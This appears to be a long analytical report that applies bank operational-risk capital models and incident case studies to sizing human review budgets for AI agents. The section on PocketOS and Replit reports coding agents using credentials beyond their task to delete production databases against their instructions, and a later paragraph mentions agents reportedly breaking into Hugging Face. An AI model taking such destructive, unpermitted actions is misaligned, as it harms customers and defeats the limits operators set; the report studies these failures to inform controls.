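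Shevchenko and Peters warn that with heavy tails, the true total can be higher than the sum of the figures, so adding them is not always cautious. Suppose ten cells have independent losses with the same Pareto tail. The 99.9% quantile of their combined loss is about 8.1 times that of one cell when α is 1.1, and about 12.9 times when α is 0.9. Multiplying one cell's quantile by ten is therefore cautious in the first case but falls well short in the second. The shortfall has the same cause as Chen and colleagues' result that sharing infinite-mean losses makes large bills more likely.

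### How one loss determines the capital figure

With heavy tails, a shortcut gives nearly the same answer as the simulation. Because a single loss usually dominates the worst years, the chance that the year's total exceeds a large amount x is roughly the expected number of losses times the chance that any one of them exceeds x:

P(annual total > x) ≈ E[N] × P(X > x)

Setting the left side to 1 − q and solving for x gives the single-loss approximation:

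capital at level q ≈ the severity quantile at level 1 − (1 − q)/E[N]

For the fleet, q is 0.999 and E[N] is 12, so the required quantile is the loss that one in 12,000 consequential errors exceeds. At an α of 1.1, that loss is $51 million, as calculated earlier. The year's other consequential errors would add only about $1 million, and the routine errors another $2.4 million.

The $51 million figure therefore depends almost entirely on a single point far out on the severity curve. Halving the number of consequential errors would reduce it by 47%, but if α were 0.9 instead of 1.1, it would be $341 million.

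No bank could measure this point directly. Shevchenko and Peters calculate that estimating a 99.9% quantile to within 10% just by sorting the data would take about 141,000 losses for one fairly heavy-tailed lognormal distribution. That is for the quantile of single losses; the quantile of annual losses for a cell with ten losses a year would take about a million. The same formula gives about 4 million errors for the fleet, or 330,000 years of records. Banks therefore had to assume a shape for the tail, which is why Moscadelli's disagreement with Dutta and Perry mattered so much.

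As a result, most banks' operational-risk capital far exceeded any loss in their own records. At the median bank using the advanced approach in 2008, the largest recorded loss was about 4% of this capital.

### What carries over to AI agents

Separating frequency from severity carries over well to AI agents, and so does sorting losses by type of activity and type of failure. An operator could divide its log by type of action (payments, deletions and messages) and then by cause, such as a misread record or an outside attack. It would need to keep this grid of categories small. In the Basel Committee's first collection, 22 of the 56 cells had fewer than 20 losses each, even though the total was more than 27,000. With 56 cells, the fleet would record one consequential error per cell every four or five years on average.

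Operators of AI agents can use the single-loss approximation too. It lets them estimate a one-in-a-thousand-year loss without a simulation and shows which assumption most affects the result. But it assumes that losses in the same year are independent, which is another reason to record one loss per fault.

Permission limits would change the shape of the severity curve. Shevchenko notes that every reported study of bank losses had found a ξ of zero or more, which means losses have no upper limit, but that a control that capped losses could make ξ negative. An agent's operator can impose such a cap on payments, which a bank can't do for court judgments.

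Bank records could also suggest how large agents' errors might be, at least in finance. The closest category is probably "execution, delivery and process management", which includes data-entry mistakes and failed transactions. The category with the largest total losses, "clients, products and business practices", is a poorer guide. A few huge losses from accounting fraud at banks' corporate clients dominated it in 2002, and these had little in common with a single wrong step by a clerk or an agent.

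The records are much less useful for estimating how often an action goes wrong. They count losses but not the transactions that ended well, so nobody can use them to calculate an error rate. When the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision collected data for *The 2002 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2003), it stopped asking banks how many transactions they processed. The 2008 report compares losses with assets instead, and finds that the typical bank had 0.82 losses of €20,000 or more a year for each €1 billion of assets. The records also usually omit mistakes that a checker caught in time, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them either. Of the three quantities that determine a review's value, the bank data can help with only severity.

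The largest difference is that capital pays for a loss after it has happened, while review is supposed to prevent it. If the fleet's operator set aside $51 million, it could survive all but about one year in a thousand, but its expected losses would be the same. Customers whose records an agent had deleted would be no better off, except perhaps through compensation.

Holding capital does, however, give tail risk an annual dollar cost that can be used to set a review budget. Reviewing all of the fleet's consequential actions would lower the reserve it needs from $51 million to $12 million. If each dollar of reserves cost the operator 10 cents a year, the smaller reserve would save about $3.9 million annually, on top of the $1.06 million in expected losses that the reviews prevent. An operator not required to hold reserves would not see the $3.9 million saving in its accounts, and could easily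 leave it out when deciding how much to spend on review.

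## Why the Basel models failed and what replaced them

Even before Basel II took effect, critics doubted that banks could model operational risk. Danielsson, Embrechts and colleagues argued in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001) that the loss databases of the time couldn't support such models. In *Infinite-Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (2006), Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin warned that with very heavy tails like the ones Moscadelli had fitted, a handful of losses can determine the whole capital figure.

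Banks used the models for about ten years anyway. In a press release of March 4, 2016, the Basel Committee (2016) proposed abolishing the Advanced Measurement Approach. It called this kind of modelling "unduly complex" and said the approach had made risk-weighted assets vary too much and left some banks with too little capital. (Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets weighted by risk, plus an amount for operational risk. Regulators divide capital by this total to judge how safe a bank is.) The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), a consultation paper issued the same day, adds that banks' modelling practices varied so widely that their results weren't comparable.

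### Capital figures that jumped

In the example fleet, a single $1 million loss can raise the fitted capital figure by $39 million, even though the agents are no more dangerous than before. With 60 errors on record and an estimated α of 1.1, the figure is $51 million. If the next error costs $1 million, a size the fleet should reach about once in 13 years, the estimate of α falls to 1.03 and the capital figure rises to $90 million.

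Switching to another type of distribution can change the capital figure just as much. The lognormal distribution shown earlier has the same median and mean as the fleet's Pareto distribution, but using it would give a figure of about $22 million.

Hadley and colleagues simulated this problem for three invented categories of bank losses, each averaging 100 losses a year. They started with ten years of records and added one year at a time. Every year they fitted nine families of curves to the sizes of the losses and discarded any that failed a standard goodness-of-fit test or implied that more than half of all losses were too small to record. They then used the best-fitting remaining curve to forecast the 99.9% quantile of the next year's total losses. The true quantile never changed, but in many of the simulations the forecasts could "fluctuate wildly year-to-year". Most of the instability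 came from the choice of curve, because the number of losses a year is fairly predictable.

The goodness-of-fit test did little to narrow the choice. In one category, the true losses had a tail index of 0.84 and therefore an infinite mean. The lognormal, whose mean is always finite, still passed the test 39 times out of 50. Hadley and colleagues explain that a thin-tailed curve can imitate a heavy tail if it implies that many small losses went unrecorded. The usual measures of fit also depend mainly on ordinary losses.

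### A forecast nobody could check

A bank can't easily check its estimate of the worst annual loss in 1,000 years. If the estimate were so low that losses would exceed it once a century, there would still be a 90% chance that ten years of records showed no loss above it.

Hadley and colleagues found a better way to choose between curves by scoring each one on how well it predicts the worst quarter of annual totals. The method worked well with 50 years of data, but banks may have to wait another 20 to 30 years to have that much.

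Regulators also considered using a less extreme quantile, according to *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*, a news report published before the 2016 proposal. This would have helped somewhat. For the fleet, using the loss exceeded once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000 would narrow the range of estimates from about a hundredfold to just over thirtyfold.

### Room to choose a lower charge

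Two banks with identical losses could report very different capital figures because each chose its own categories, thresholds and curves. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) proposed standardising the models instead of abolishing them in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, but even they accepted that the results were difficult to compare.

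Large banks were attracted to the approach because they expected it to lower their capital requirements, according to *Understanding banking regulatory requirements*, a guide from the training company Intuition. A bank whose data fitted several curves equally well therefore had a financial reason to choose the one with the thinnest tail.

In the 2008 data, banks using or preparing to use the approach held less capital relative to income than other banks. This doesn't prove that they chose their curves to reduce their capital, since banks with better controls may have been more likely to apply. But a regulator would have struggled to tell the two explanations apart, because the data rarely ruled out the curve that required less capital.

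Banks had some reason to avoid sudden changes in their capital estimates, up or down. An overestimate tied up money they could have used elsewhere, and Hadley and colleagues note that regulators scrutinized any large reduction the next year.

### Settlements after the 2008 crisis

Between 2009 and August 2016, banks agreed to 188 settlements of criminal and civil cases for a total of $219 billion, an average of about $1.2 billion each. Hadley and colleagues take these figures from *The Economist*, which also found that eleven firms had paid penalties worth more than a tenth of their market value. In the Basel Committee's 2008 collection, some 10 million losses of all kinds totaled €64.2 billion, less than half the settlement total. The two counts cover different banks and periods, but a model fitted to the earlier losses would have had few examples as large as these settlements.

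Banks' loss databases also recorded large losses late. Peters and colleagues report that most lawsuits from the 2007–08 crisis were settled only by 2012 or 2013. Banks usually set money aside just a few weeks before a settlement, because an opponent who learned the amount could use it in negotiations. A bank could therefore know that a huge loss was coming while its loss database, and the capital model that relied on it, did not include that loss.

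The simpler approaches, which set capital as a percentage of gross income, did no better. In 2014 the Basel Committee observed that capital requirements under these approaches had stayed level or even fallen while operational losses became more frequent and more severe. Peters and colleagues point out that nobody had updated the percentages since 2004. The Committee therefore had to replace the simpler approaches as well as abolish the models.

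### The standardised formula

The Committee finalized the replacement in December 2017. It starts with a business indicator, which measures a bank's size using three years of accounts. The indicator combines income from interest, leases and dividends with amounts for services and trading. The business indicator component (BIC) is the sum of 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that.

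The formula then adjusts this amount for the bank's past losses:

capital = BIC × ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the last ten years. The logarithm and the power of 0.8 both reduce the effect of large losses. When LC equals BIC, the logarithm is 1 and the bank must hold capital equal to its BIC. Banks with a business indicator of €1 billion or less normally don't apply the adjustment.

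A bank with an indicator of €2 billion has a BIC of €270 million (€120 million + €150 million). The following table shows how much capital it would have to hold at different levels of past losses.

| Average annual losses | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 0.54 | €146 million |
| €9 million | €135 million | 0.83 | €224 million |
| €18 million | €270 million | 1.00 | €270 million |
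| €36 million | €540 million | 1.24 | €335 million |
| €180 million | €2.7 billion | 2.08 | €562 million |

Doubling the losses from €18 million to €36 million a year raises the charge by only 24%.

After a decade of work on extreme quantiles, the Committee had returned to using an average. A ten-year average is as unreliable here as in the fleet's log, but the formula gives it less influence on the capital figure. Suppose the fleet has ten years of records with typical losses, and then one error costs $10.2 million. The capital figure would rise by about 60% using the fitted Pareto tail, and by about 34% using the Basel formula with a starting multiplier of 1. The Basel figure would fall again ten years later, when the loss dropped out of the average.

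### Which objections still apply

Peters and colleagues published their criticism in July 2016, so it concerns the Committee's first version of the formula. That version had the same general shape as the final one but gave extra weight to large losses. It added together 7 times average annual losses, 7 times the average annual losses from events above €10 million, and 5 times the average from events above €100 million. A loss of more than €100 million counted 19 times, compared with 7 times for a small one. In the final formula, every loss counts 15 times.

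They first objected that the charge was unstable. They simulated 1,000 years of losses at banks whose risks and business indicator stayed the same, with about 1,000 losses a year, ten of them from a heavy-tailed lognormal distribution. The charge could more than double from one year to the next. The indicator was only €2 billion, even for a bank that lost an average of €769 million a year, so the result is hard to apply to real banks. In a second test with a more plausible indicator of about €14.7 billion, the charge still sometimes reached twice its long-run average.

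The final formula reacts less to a single large loss. For a bank with an indicator of €2 billion and €18 million a year in small losses, one €180 million loss would have raised the charge by 31% under the 2016 version, compared with 24% under the final one. Doubling the charge under the final formula would take a loss of about €1.4 billion. But if two banks have the same indicator, the formula gives the same charge to one that loses €36 million a year to card fraud and one that lost €360 million once in ten years, although the second probably has the heavier tail.

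Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, found that the first version of the approach did not respond properly to changes in a bank's risk or distinguish between banks with different risks. Peters and colleagues complained that it treated earthquakes, cyber-attacks and human errors as if they had the same causes, and the final formula still pools them.

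The replacement still leaves out three of the four kinds of information that the old models had to use: other banks' losses, scenarios and evidence about current controls. So if a bank fixes a dangerous weakness, its capital requirement doesn't fall until its recorded losses do, and if it enters a risky new business, the requirement rises only as its income or losses grow. Leaving out the scenarios may have done less harm than Peters and colleagues suggest, though, because the banks' experts seem to have imagined tails that were much too thin.

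They also predicted that banks would hide losses, for example by ignoring them, moving them to another risk category or splitting them into smaller ones. Splitting worked in the 2016 version because thirteen losses of about €9 million counted far less than a single loss of €120 million. It no longer helps unless the pieces are too small to record. A bank can still lower its required capital by leaving a loss out altogether, since at a multiplier of 1, each €10 million loss it records adds about €4.4 million to the requirement for ten years.

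Their last objection was that a large bank could reduce its charge by splitting itself in two. In one of their examples, a bank with an indicator of €32 billion would save about 7%. Under the final formula, with the same loss component, it would save a little over 1%. For a bank with an indicator of €70 billion, the saving falls from 11% to 6%. Large banks still have an incentive to split because the percentage charged still rises with size, but the saving is probably too small to justify it.

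One defence of the formula is that a crude rule can be better than a precise one that depends on unknown quantities. Supervisors can recalculate the charge from a bank's accounts and loss records, and two banks with the same figures face the same charge. By comparison, the fleet's 60 errors are consistent with capital figures from $9 million to $940 million. A rule that was always wrong by a factor of three would do better than a model whose estimate fell near either end of that range.

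This defence works for setting capital requirements because a regulator mainly needs a total that banks can't easily manipulate. It is less convincing when the goal is to reduce risk, because the formula doesn't help a bank decide which activities to check.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The United States has not finished the change. Its largest banks must still calculate their capital under two frameworks, one of them based on internal models, and meet the stricter result. On March 19, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the two other federal bank regulators proposed removing the model-based framework (OCC, *Regulatory Capital*, 2026). On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the Fed to approve the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

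The proposal would tie the operational-risk charge to business volume and remove the adjustment for past losses. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the charge would be reduced for some activities with lower observed risk, such as investment management. Onepoint, a consulting firm, estimates in *Basel III Endgame* that the largest banks' risk-weighted assets for operational risk would fall from $1,745 billion to $927 billion. Onepoint adds that regulators set this charge together with a separate capital buffer based on stress tests, so the fall can't be judged on its own.

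Banks had complained that a 2023 proposal would charge them again for losses already covered by the stress tests. The law firm Moore & Van Allen reports that the new version partly reflects this complaint. In a joint comment letter from June (Financial Services Forum, 2026), bank trade groups argue that some overlap remains and that the charge is still too high.

The European Union's new operational-risk rules were due to take effect in January 2025, according to *Op risk managers say models will survive phase-out of AMA*. The law firm A&O Shearman confirms that EU law no longer lets banks use internal models to calculate their operational-risk capital charge. The EU also left out the adjustment for past losses. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority announced in January 2025 that it would postpone its version of the Basel rules until January 1, 2027.

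Basel III lets national regulators set the loss multiplier to 1 for every bank. Past losses then no longer make the capital charge unstable, and banks can't lower the charge by hiding them. But a bank with a terrible record must hold as much capital as an equally large bank with a clean one. The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, objected that this turns the charge into a tax that grows with a bank's size.

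Many banks see new uses for the models in everyday risk management, according to ORX (2024), an association through which banks share loss data. A bank can learn something from a rough estimate of its tail losses even if the estimate is too unstable to set its legal capital requirement.

### What this means for an oversight budget

An operator that ties its review budget to a fitted tail will see the budget jump as the banks' capital figures did. Reviewing all of the fleet's consequential actions currently saves $413 per action, $88 from lower expected losses and $325 from smaller reserves. After one more error costing $1 million, the same calculation gives about $850. A specialist check costing $500 per action would then appear to save more than it costs, although the agents' true risk was the same.

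The $2 review is worthwhile both before and after that loss, which suggests a better way to use the model. The operator can calculate a check's value under several plausible tails and adopt it if it is worth the money under all of them. When the answer depends on the tail, as it does for the $500 check, more analysis of the same 60 errors is unlikely to show whether the check is worthwhile. Tighter permission limits might settle the question, because they make the rarest losses smaller whichever tail is right.

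The operator could follow the Basel formula and base the total budget on something steadier than past losses. The number of consequential actions, weighted by their exposure, would be a better basis than the number of all actions, because 99.9% of the fleet's actions are routine. The operator can get both the count and the exposures from the agents' permissions and activity logs, so the budget would grow when an agent was given access to larger payments, before any of those payments went wrong.

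If a team must pay for more review whenever it records an expensive error, it has the same reason as a bank to leave errors out. It could also favour a thin-tailed curve, and 60 errors would seldom be enough to show that the curve was wrong. The operator can reduce both problems by having someone outside the team choose the curve and threshold in advance, and by not letting each new log entry change the team's budget automatically. The American proposal is similar. Moore & Van Allen note that banks would still have to collect loss data and keep an operational-risk department independent of their business lines, even though past losses would no longer affect the charge.

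## Single actions that outweighed years of small errors

Bank loss records give the size of a large loss but rarely show how it got past the bank's controls. For a few large errors, regulators and courts have worked out what happened, sometimes minute by minute, and described which checks the firm had and what its staff were watching. Records of errors by AI agents are less detailed, and in one prominent case it is still disputed whether an agent was involved.

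### Knight Capital's software update

In 2012, Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). (Srivastava and Sah use a lower figure, $440 million.) The example fleet's routine errors would take about 190 years to cost as much.

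The loss began with a routine software update. A technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges but missed the eighth, which still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when 212 customer orders arrived with this setting, the eighth server ran the old function. Power Peg was supposed to stop once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and never retested the function. The server therefore kept sending orders, which led to 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each customer order.

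Knight's staff could have found the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees, each naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the software couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

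The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a second check of the update could have prevented the loss. Enforcing the $2 million limit would have made the loss far smaller. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both purchases and short sales. If these built up at an even pace, the account passed $2 million in about a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions. At that rate, it would have lost about $140,000 on $2 million.

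Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote live prices. It fixed that system and added a checklist item, but did not consider whether other systems could also send wrong orders. The loss in August was about 60 times larger. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

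### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's securities firm in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field and created an order worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

Before sending the order, the trader checked a field that normally shows the basket's value, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. A price feed had failed, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of the index price. The resulting −58,000,000 looked right for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

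A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) classes 65 of them as hard blocks, which traders could not override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all together without scrolling through the list. One soft block, at the bottom of the list, was for baskets above $100 million, but because of the failed feed, its message showed only that the value couldn't be found. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that did show a total, about $196 billion after the hard blocks.

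Automated controls blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the order, or 94% of its value. The remaining $24.6 billion was more than 400 times the intended sale. The trading software spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares about 14 minutes after the order was sent, when the trader noticed an odd position on another screen and cancelled the rest. The firm lost $48 million on the trades. The two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million, which was more than the trading loss.

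Other people were supposed to be watching, but the team that usually monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about very large orders. Staff on that desk were calling colleagues and checking the news to find out why European share prices had dropped. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order and followed up four hours later.

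The firm already knew about some of these weaknesses. In 2018 it had lost $2.7 million on a trade after staff handled alerts in sequence because their software did not rank them by size. Its internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks. After a small loss that November, a trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

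The FCA found that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. London added the same limit 11 days after the error. That limit would still allow a mistaken $3 billion order, about fifty times what the trader had intended and twice what the firm sold.

### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

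In August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company whose large loan it administered. Instead it sent about $900 million, as Banking Dive reported, and accidentally repaid the loan. The loan wasn't due for another three years, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). The payment went through even though three people had handled it.

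The bank's software could handle the interest payment only if staff entered it as a repayment of the whole loan and directed the principal to an internal account. The trial court found that redirecting the principal required changing three settings, but staff changed only one. One employee entered the payment, a second checked it, and a more senior employee approved it. All three believed the one setting was enough.

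If two checkers each catch 80% of errors and their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. But if both share the misunderstanding that caused an error, the second checker is likely to miss it too.

A simple cap on payments would sometimes have blocked legitimate ones, because a bank that administers large loans occasionally has to send $900 million. Comparing each payment with the amount due would have been more useful, since the mistaken payment was about 115 times the amount due.

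The loss kept changing over the next two years. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but ten asset managers refused, and in February 2021 a judge ruled that the lenders could keep $504 million. (The appeals court's opinion, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), gives $558.6 million, which is the total debt owed to the lenders that refused.) The appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022, and Law360's case tracker, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), lists agreements between Citi and the lenders that December. An entry made in early 2021 would have shown a loss of half a billion dollars, but the final cost was probably little more than legal fees and the lost use of the money.

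### Deleted data at PocketOS and TV4

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live data its customers relied on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete, with a single command, a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups, which Railway stored on the same volume. Abdelwahab's post for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, shows the same command.

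PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed the holder to delete live data. An operator who ranked the agent's tasks for review by their stated purpose would probably have put this one near the bottom, although it put the company's entire database at risk.

The agent's written instructions also prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes, according to a user's posts reported by Fortune (2025). Both agents' permissions allowed actions that their instructions prohibited. Both agents later generated explanations listing the rules they had broken, but these explanations are weak evidence of what caused the errors.

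Crane restored PocketOS from a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss", but Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported. The lasting damage therefore seems to have been the disruption and the repair work. Crane's account, written before the recovery, doesn't give a dollar figure.

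Railway already had a control that might have prevented most of the harm. When a customer deleted a volume through its website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data, but when software sent the same request, Railway deleted the volume immediately. It has since extended the delay to requests from software.

It is less clear what happened at the Swedish broadcaster TV4, which in October 2026 postponed a reality show, *The Challenge*, about a month before its premiere. Örn's *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026) summarises a newspaper report in which unnamed sources said that the production company had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit, losing many hundreds of days of work. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the AI claim as disputed from the start. TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to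 Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The trade journalist Jenny Priestley also reports the broadcaster's denial in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026).

The raw footage survived, but a backup had failed, so editors have to cut the whole season again. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the premiere has moved to 2027. These reports don't give a dollar figure for the loss. If the edit had taken 500 working days at $600 a day, replacing it would cost $300,000, plus the cost of the delay. A working backup would have avoided most of this, whoever or whatever deleted the edit.

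### Would limits or more reviewers have helped?

| Case | What the action appeared to be | Lasting direct loss | Limit that could have prevented most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | A software update | Over $460 million | An automatic stop at $2 million |
| Citigroup | A $58 million share sale | $48 million | A cap on the basket's total value |
| Revlon | A $7.8 million interest payment | Most of the money recovered | A hold on payments far above the amount due |
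| PocketOS | A task in a test environment | Over 30 hours of disruption | A token that could change only web addresses |
| TV4 | Disputed | A season to re-edit | No right to delete, if an agent was responsible |

All these actions looked routine, leaving aside TV4, where the facts are disputed. This complicates any budget that sends consequential actions to reviewers, because staff must first recognise them. The exposure was easier to foresee than the error. Knight could have worked out how much its router could trade, and Railway knew what its tokens allowed. These cases therefore favour sorting actions by the permissions behind them, as the Australian guidance on agents implies, rather than by their descriptions.

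In three of the cases, the company already had a suitable control elsewhere. Citigroup used its basket limit in New York, and Railway delayed deletions made through its website. Knight automatically shut down certain strategies in one of its trading groups when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Extending these controls would probably have cost much less than hiring enough people to watch every order or deletion.

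A limit is only useful if the people it restrains can't easily change it. In another Citigroup system, traders changed the maximum order size about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, and 31 of those changes raised the limit.

Knight also needed a cap on its total trading, because its loss came from millions of separate orders. Harm can build up across many agents too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR attributed the attack to hundreds of agents acting together.

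More reviewers would have helped in some places. A second technician might well have noticed that Knight had missed a server, but once trading began, Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, and extra staff would have been watching the same slow screen. Citigroup had several teams receiving alerts, and another person facing 711 warnings might have dismissed them too, though it would take experiments on approval habits, not one incident, to measure how often this happens. A clear display of the order's total value at the start would probably have helped more. For PocketOS, a person asked to approve the deletion might have stopped it if the request had made clear that the volume held live data.

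### What case reports leave out

Regulators and journalists investigate these errors because the losses were large or the story was striking. A payment that a second checker stops doesn't end up in court, so case reports make review look less effective than it is. The Revlon error could have happened even if the three-person procedure caught 99% of mistakes. Case reports also leave out limits that worked, for the same reason.

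Like bank loss records, case reports omit the actions that went well, so they can't show how often an update like Knight's goes wrong. Databases of AI incidents contain more cases but usually omit the successful actions too.

Even when the error rate is unknown, we can use the loss from a single case to estimate how likely an error must be for a check to be worth its cost. Suppose a second technician's check cost $200 and would catch 80% of errors like Knight's. If such an error lost $460 million, the check would be worth its cost if the chance of one were above about 1 in 1.8 million per update.

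Hindsight makes this calculation look easier than it was. The SEC knew which step had failed, but Knight would have had to choose which of the many steps that might fail to check. If 5,000 steps a day had each seemed to need a $200 check, checking them all would have cost $1 million a day. The 97 emails stand out now because everyone knows what they meant. We can't judge whether staff should have acted on them without knowing how many similar messages they received on ordinary mornings.

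The people who wrote these accounts also had their own purposes. The SEC and the British regulators were explaining why firms had broken rules, so they focused on missing controls. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings. Crane was a customer in a crisis who had already contacted lawyers, and TV4 has a reputation to protect. The accounts agree most on physical events, such as a deletion or a trade, and less on who was to blame.

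An operator can avoid some of these gaps in its own records. It can log near misses and count the warnings that staff overrode without harm. It should also record each loss before and after recoveries, with the date of each estimate. Otherwise an error like the mistaken Revlon payment could stay in the log as a $504 million loss after the bank had recovered the money, and distort any tail fitted to the log.

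## Measuring how severe AI errors are and forecasting the worst

Bank losses are heavy-tailed, but losses from AI errors might not be. Finding out would require a long list of AI errors with the dollar loss from each. Most public data instead rate errors on a severity scale, which ranks them but doesn't give their dollar losses.

### Rating wrong answers

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) tested whether language models with the same error rate make equally severe errors. Wang asked 21 open-weight (downloadable) models 10,000 questions on subjects including law, biology and finance. Two other AI models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A correct answer scores 0, a slip that preserves the gist scores 1 or less, and a confidently stated fabrication scores 3.5 or 4.

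To compare the models, Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of errors that score m or more. With each extra point of severity, this number falls to a tenth when b is 1 but only to about a third when b is 0.5, so a lower b means a heavier tail.

Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of b, meaning that their 95% ranges did not overlap. That count uses human scores. With the AI judges' scores alone it was 31. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but their values of b were 0.66 and 1.12. (The error rates are so high partly because the harder questions include traps meant to elicit invented answers.)

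The values of b are less comparable than they look, because Wang started the fit at different scores for different models. In the AI-judged data, the fit for DeepSeek-V3.2 starts at 0.5 and covers all of its errors, while the fit for Ministral-14B starts at 2.5 and covers only the worst 4%. When every fit started at the same score, the number of clearly different pairs of models ranged from 38 when the fits started at 2 to only two when they started at 3. The starting score also changes the apparent effect of model size. Among the 14 models that use all their parameters for every word, the larger ones have heavier tails under Wang's starting scores but lighter tails when every fit starts at 1.5.

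Wang also made a simpler comparison that doesn't require fitting a curve, counting each model's errors that scored 3 or more. In 58 pairs of models, the error rates were similar but these counts differed significantly. The general finding therefore seems sound, although b is an unreliable way to rank particular models. The finding also covers only open-weight models, and none that reason at length before answering.

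No model's scores followed a pure power law. For 13 of the 21 models, the scores best fit a stretched exponential, which has a lighter tail than any power law. Scores on a scale that stops at 4 can't be heavy-tailed in the sense used for money. Wang instead calls a model's errors heavy-tailed if high scores are more common than an exponential curve would predict.

### From severity scores to money

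Whether the costs of these errors are heavy-tailed depends on how quickly cost rises with score. Suppose an error with score m costs c × 10^(km), so that each extra point multiplies the cost by 10^k. Solving for m and substituting it into Wang's formula shows that the number of errors costing more than x is proportional to x^(−b/k). This is a Pareto tail with α = b/k, at least up to the cost of an error that scores 4.

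| Each extra point multiplies the cost by | α for DeepSeek-V3.2 | α for Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The same scores could come from a fairly light tail or from one so heavy that, without the ceiling, the average harm would be infinite. Seismologists can convert magnitude to energy because they know that each step in magnitude releases about 32 times as much, but no such fixed rate converts the score of a wrong answer to harm. An invented court ruling does no harm if the reader is merely curious, but a great deal if a lawyer relies on it.

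Actions are even harder to rate on a scale of factual errors. A misplaced digit might score 0.5 in an answer about history but cost millions in a payment. The Citigroup trader created the $444 billion order by entering the right number in the wrong box.

### Incident databases

Databases of AI incidents record harm that has happened, and they usually rate how severe it was. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and privacy harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5.

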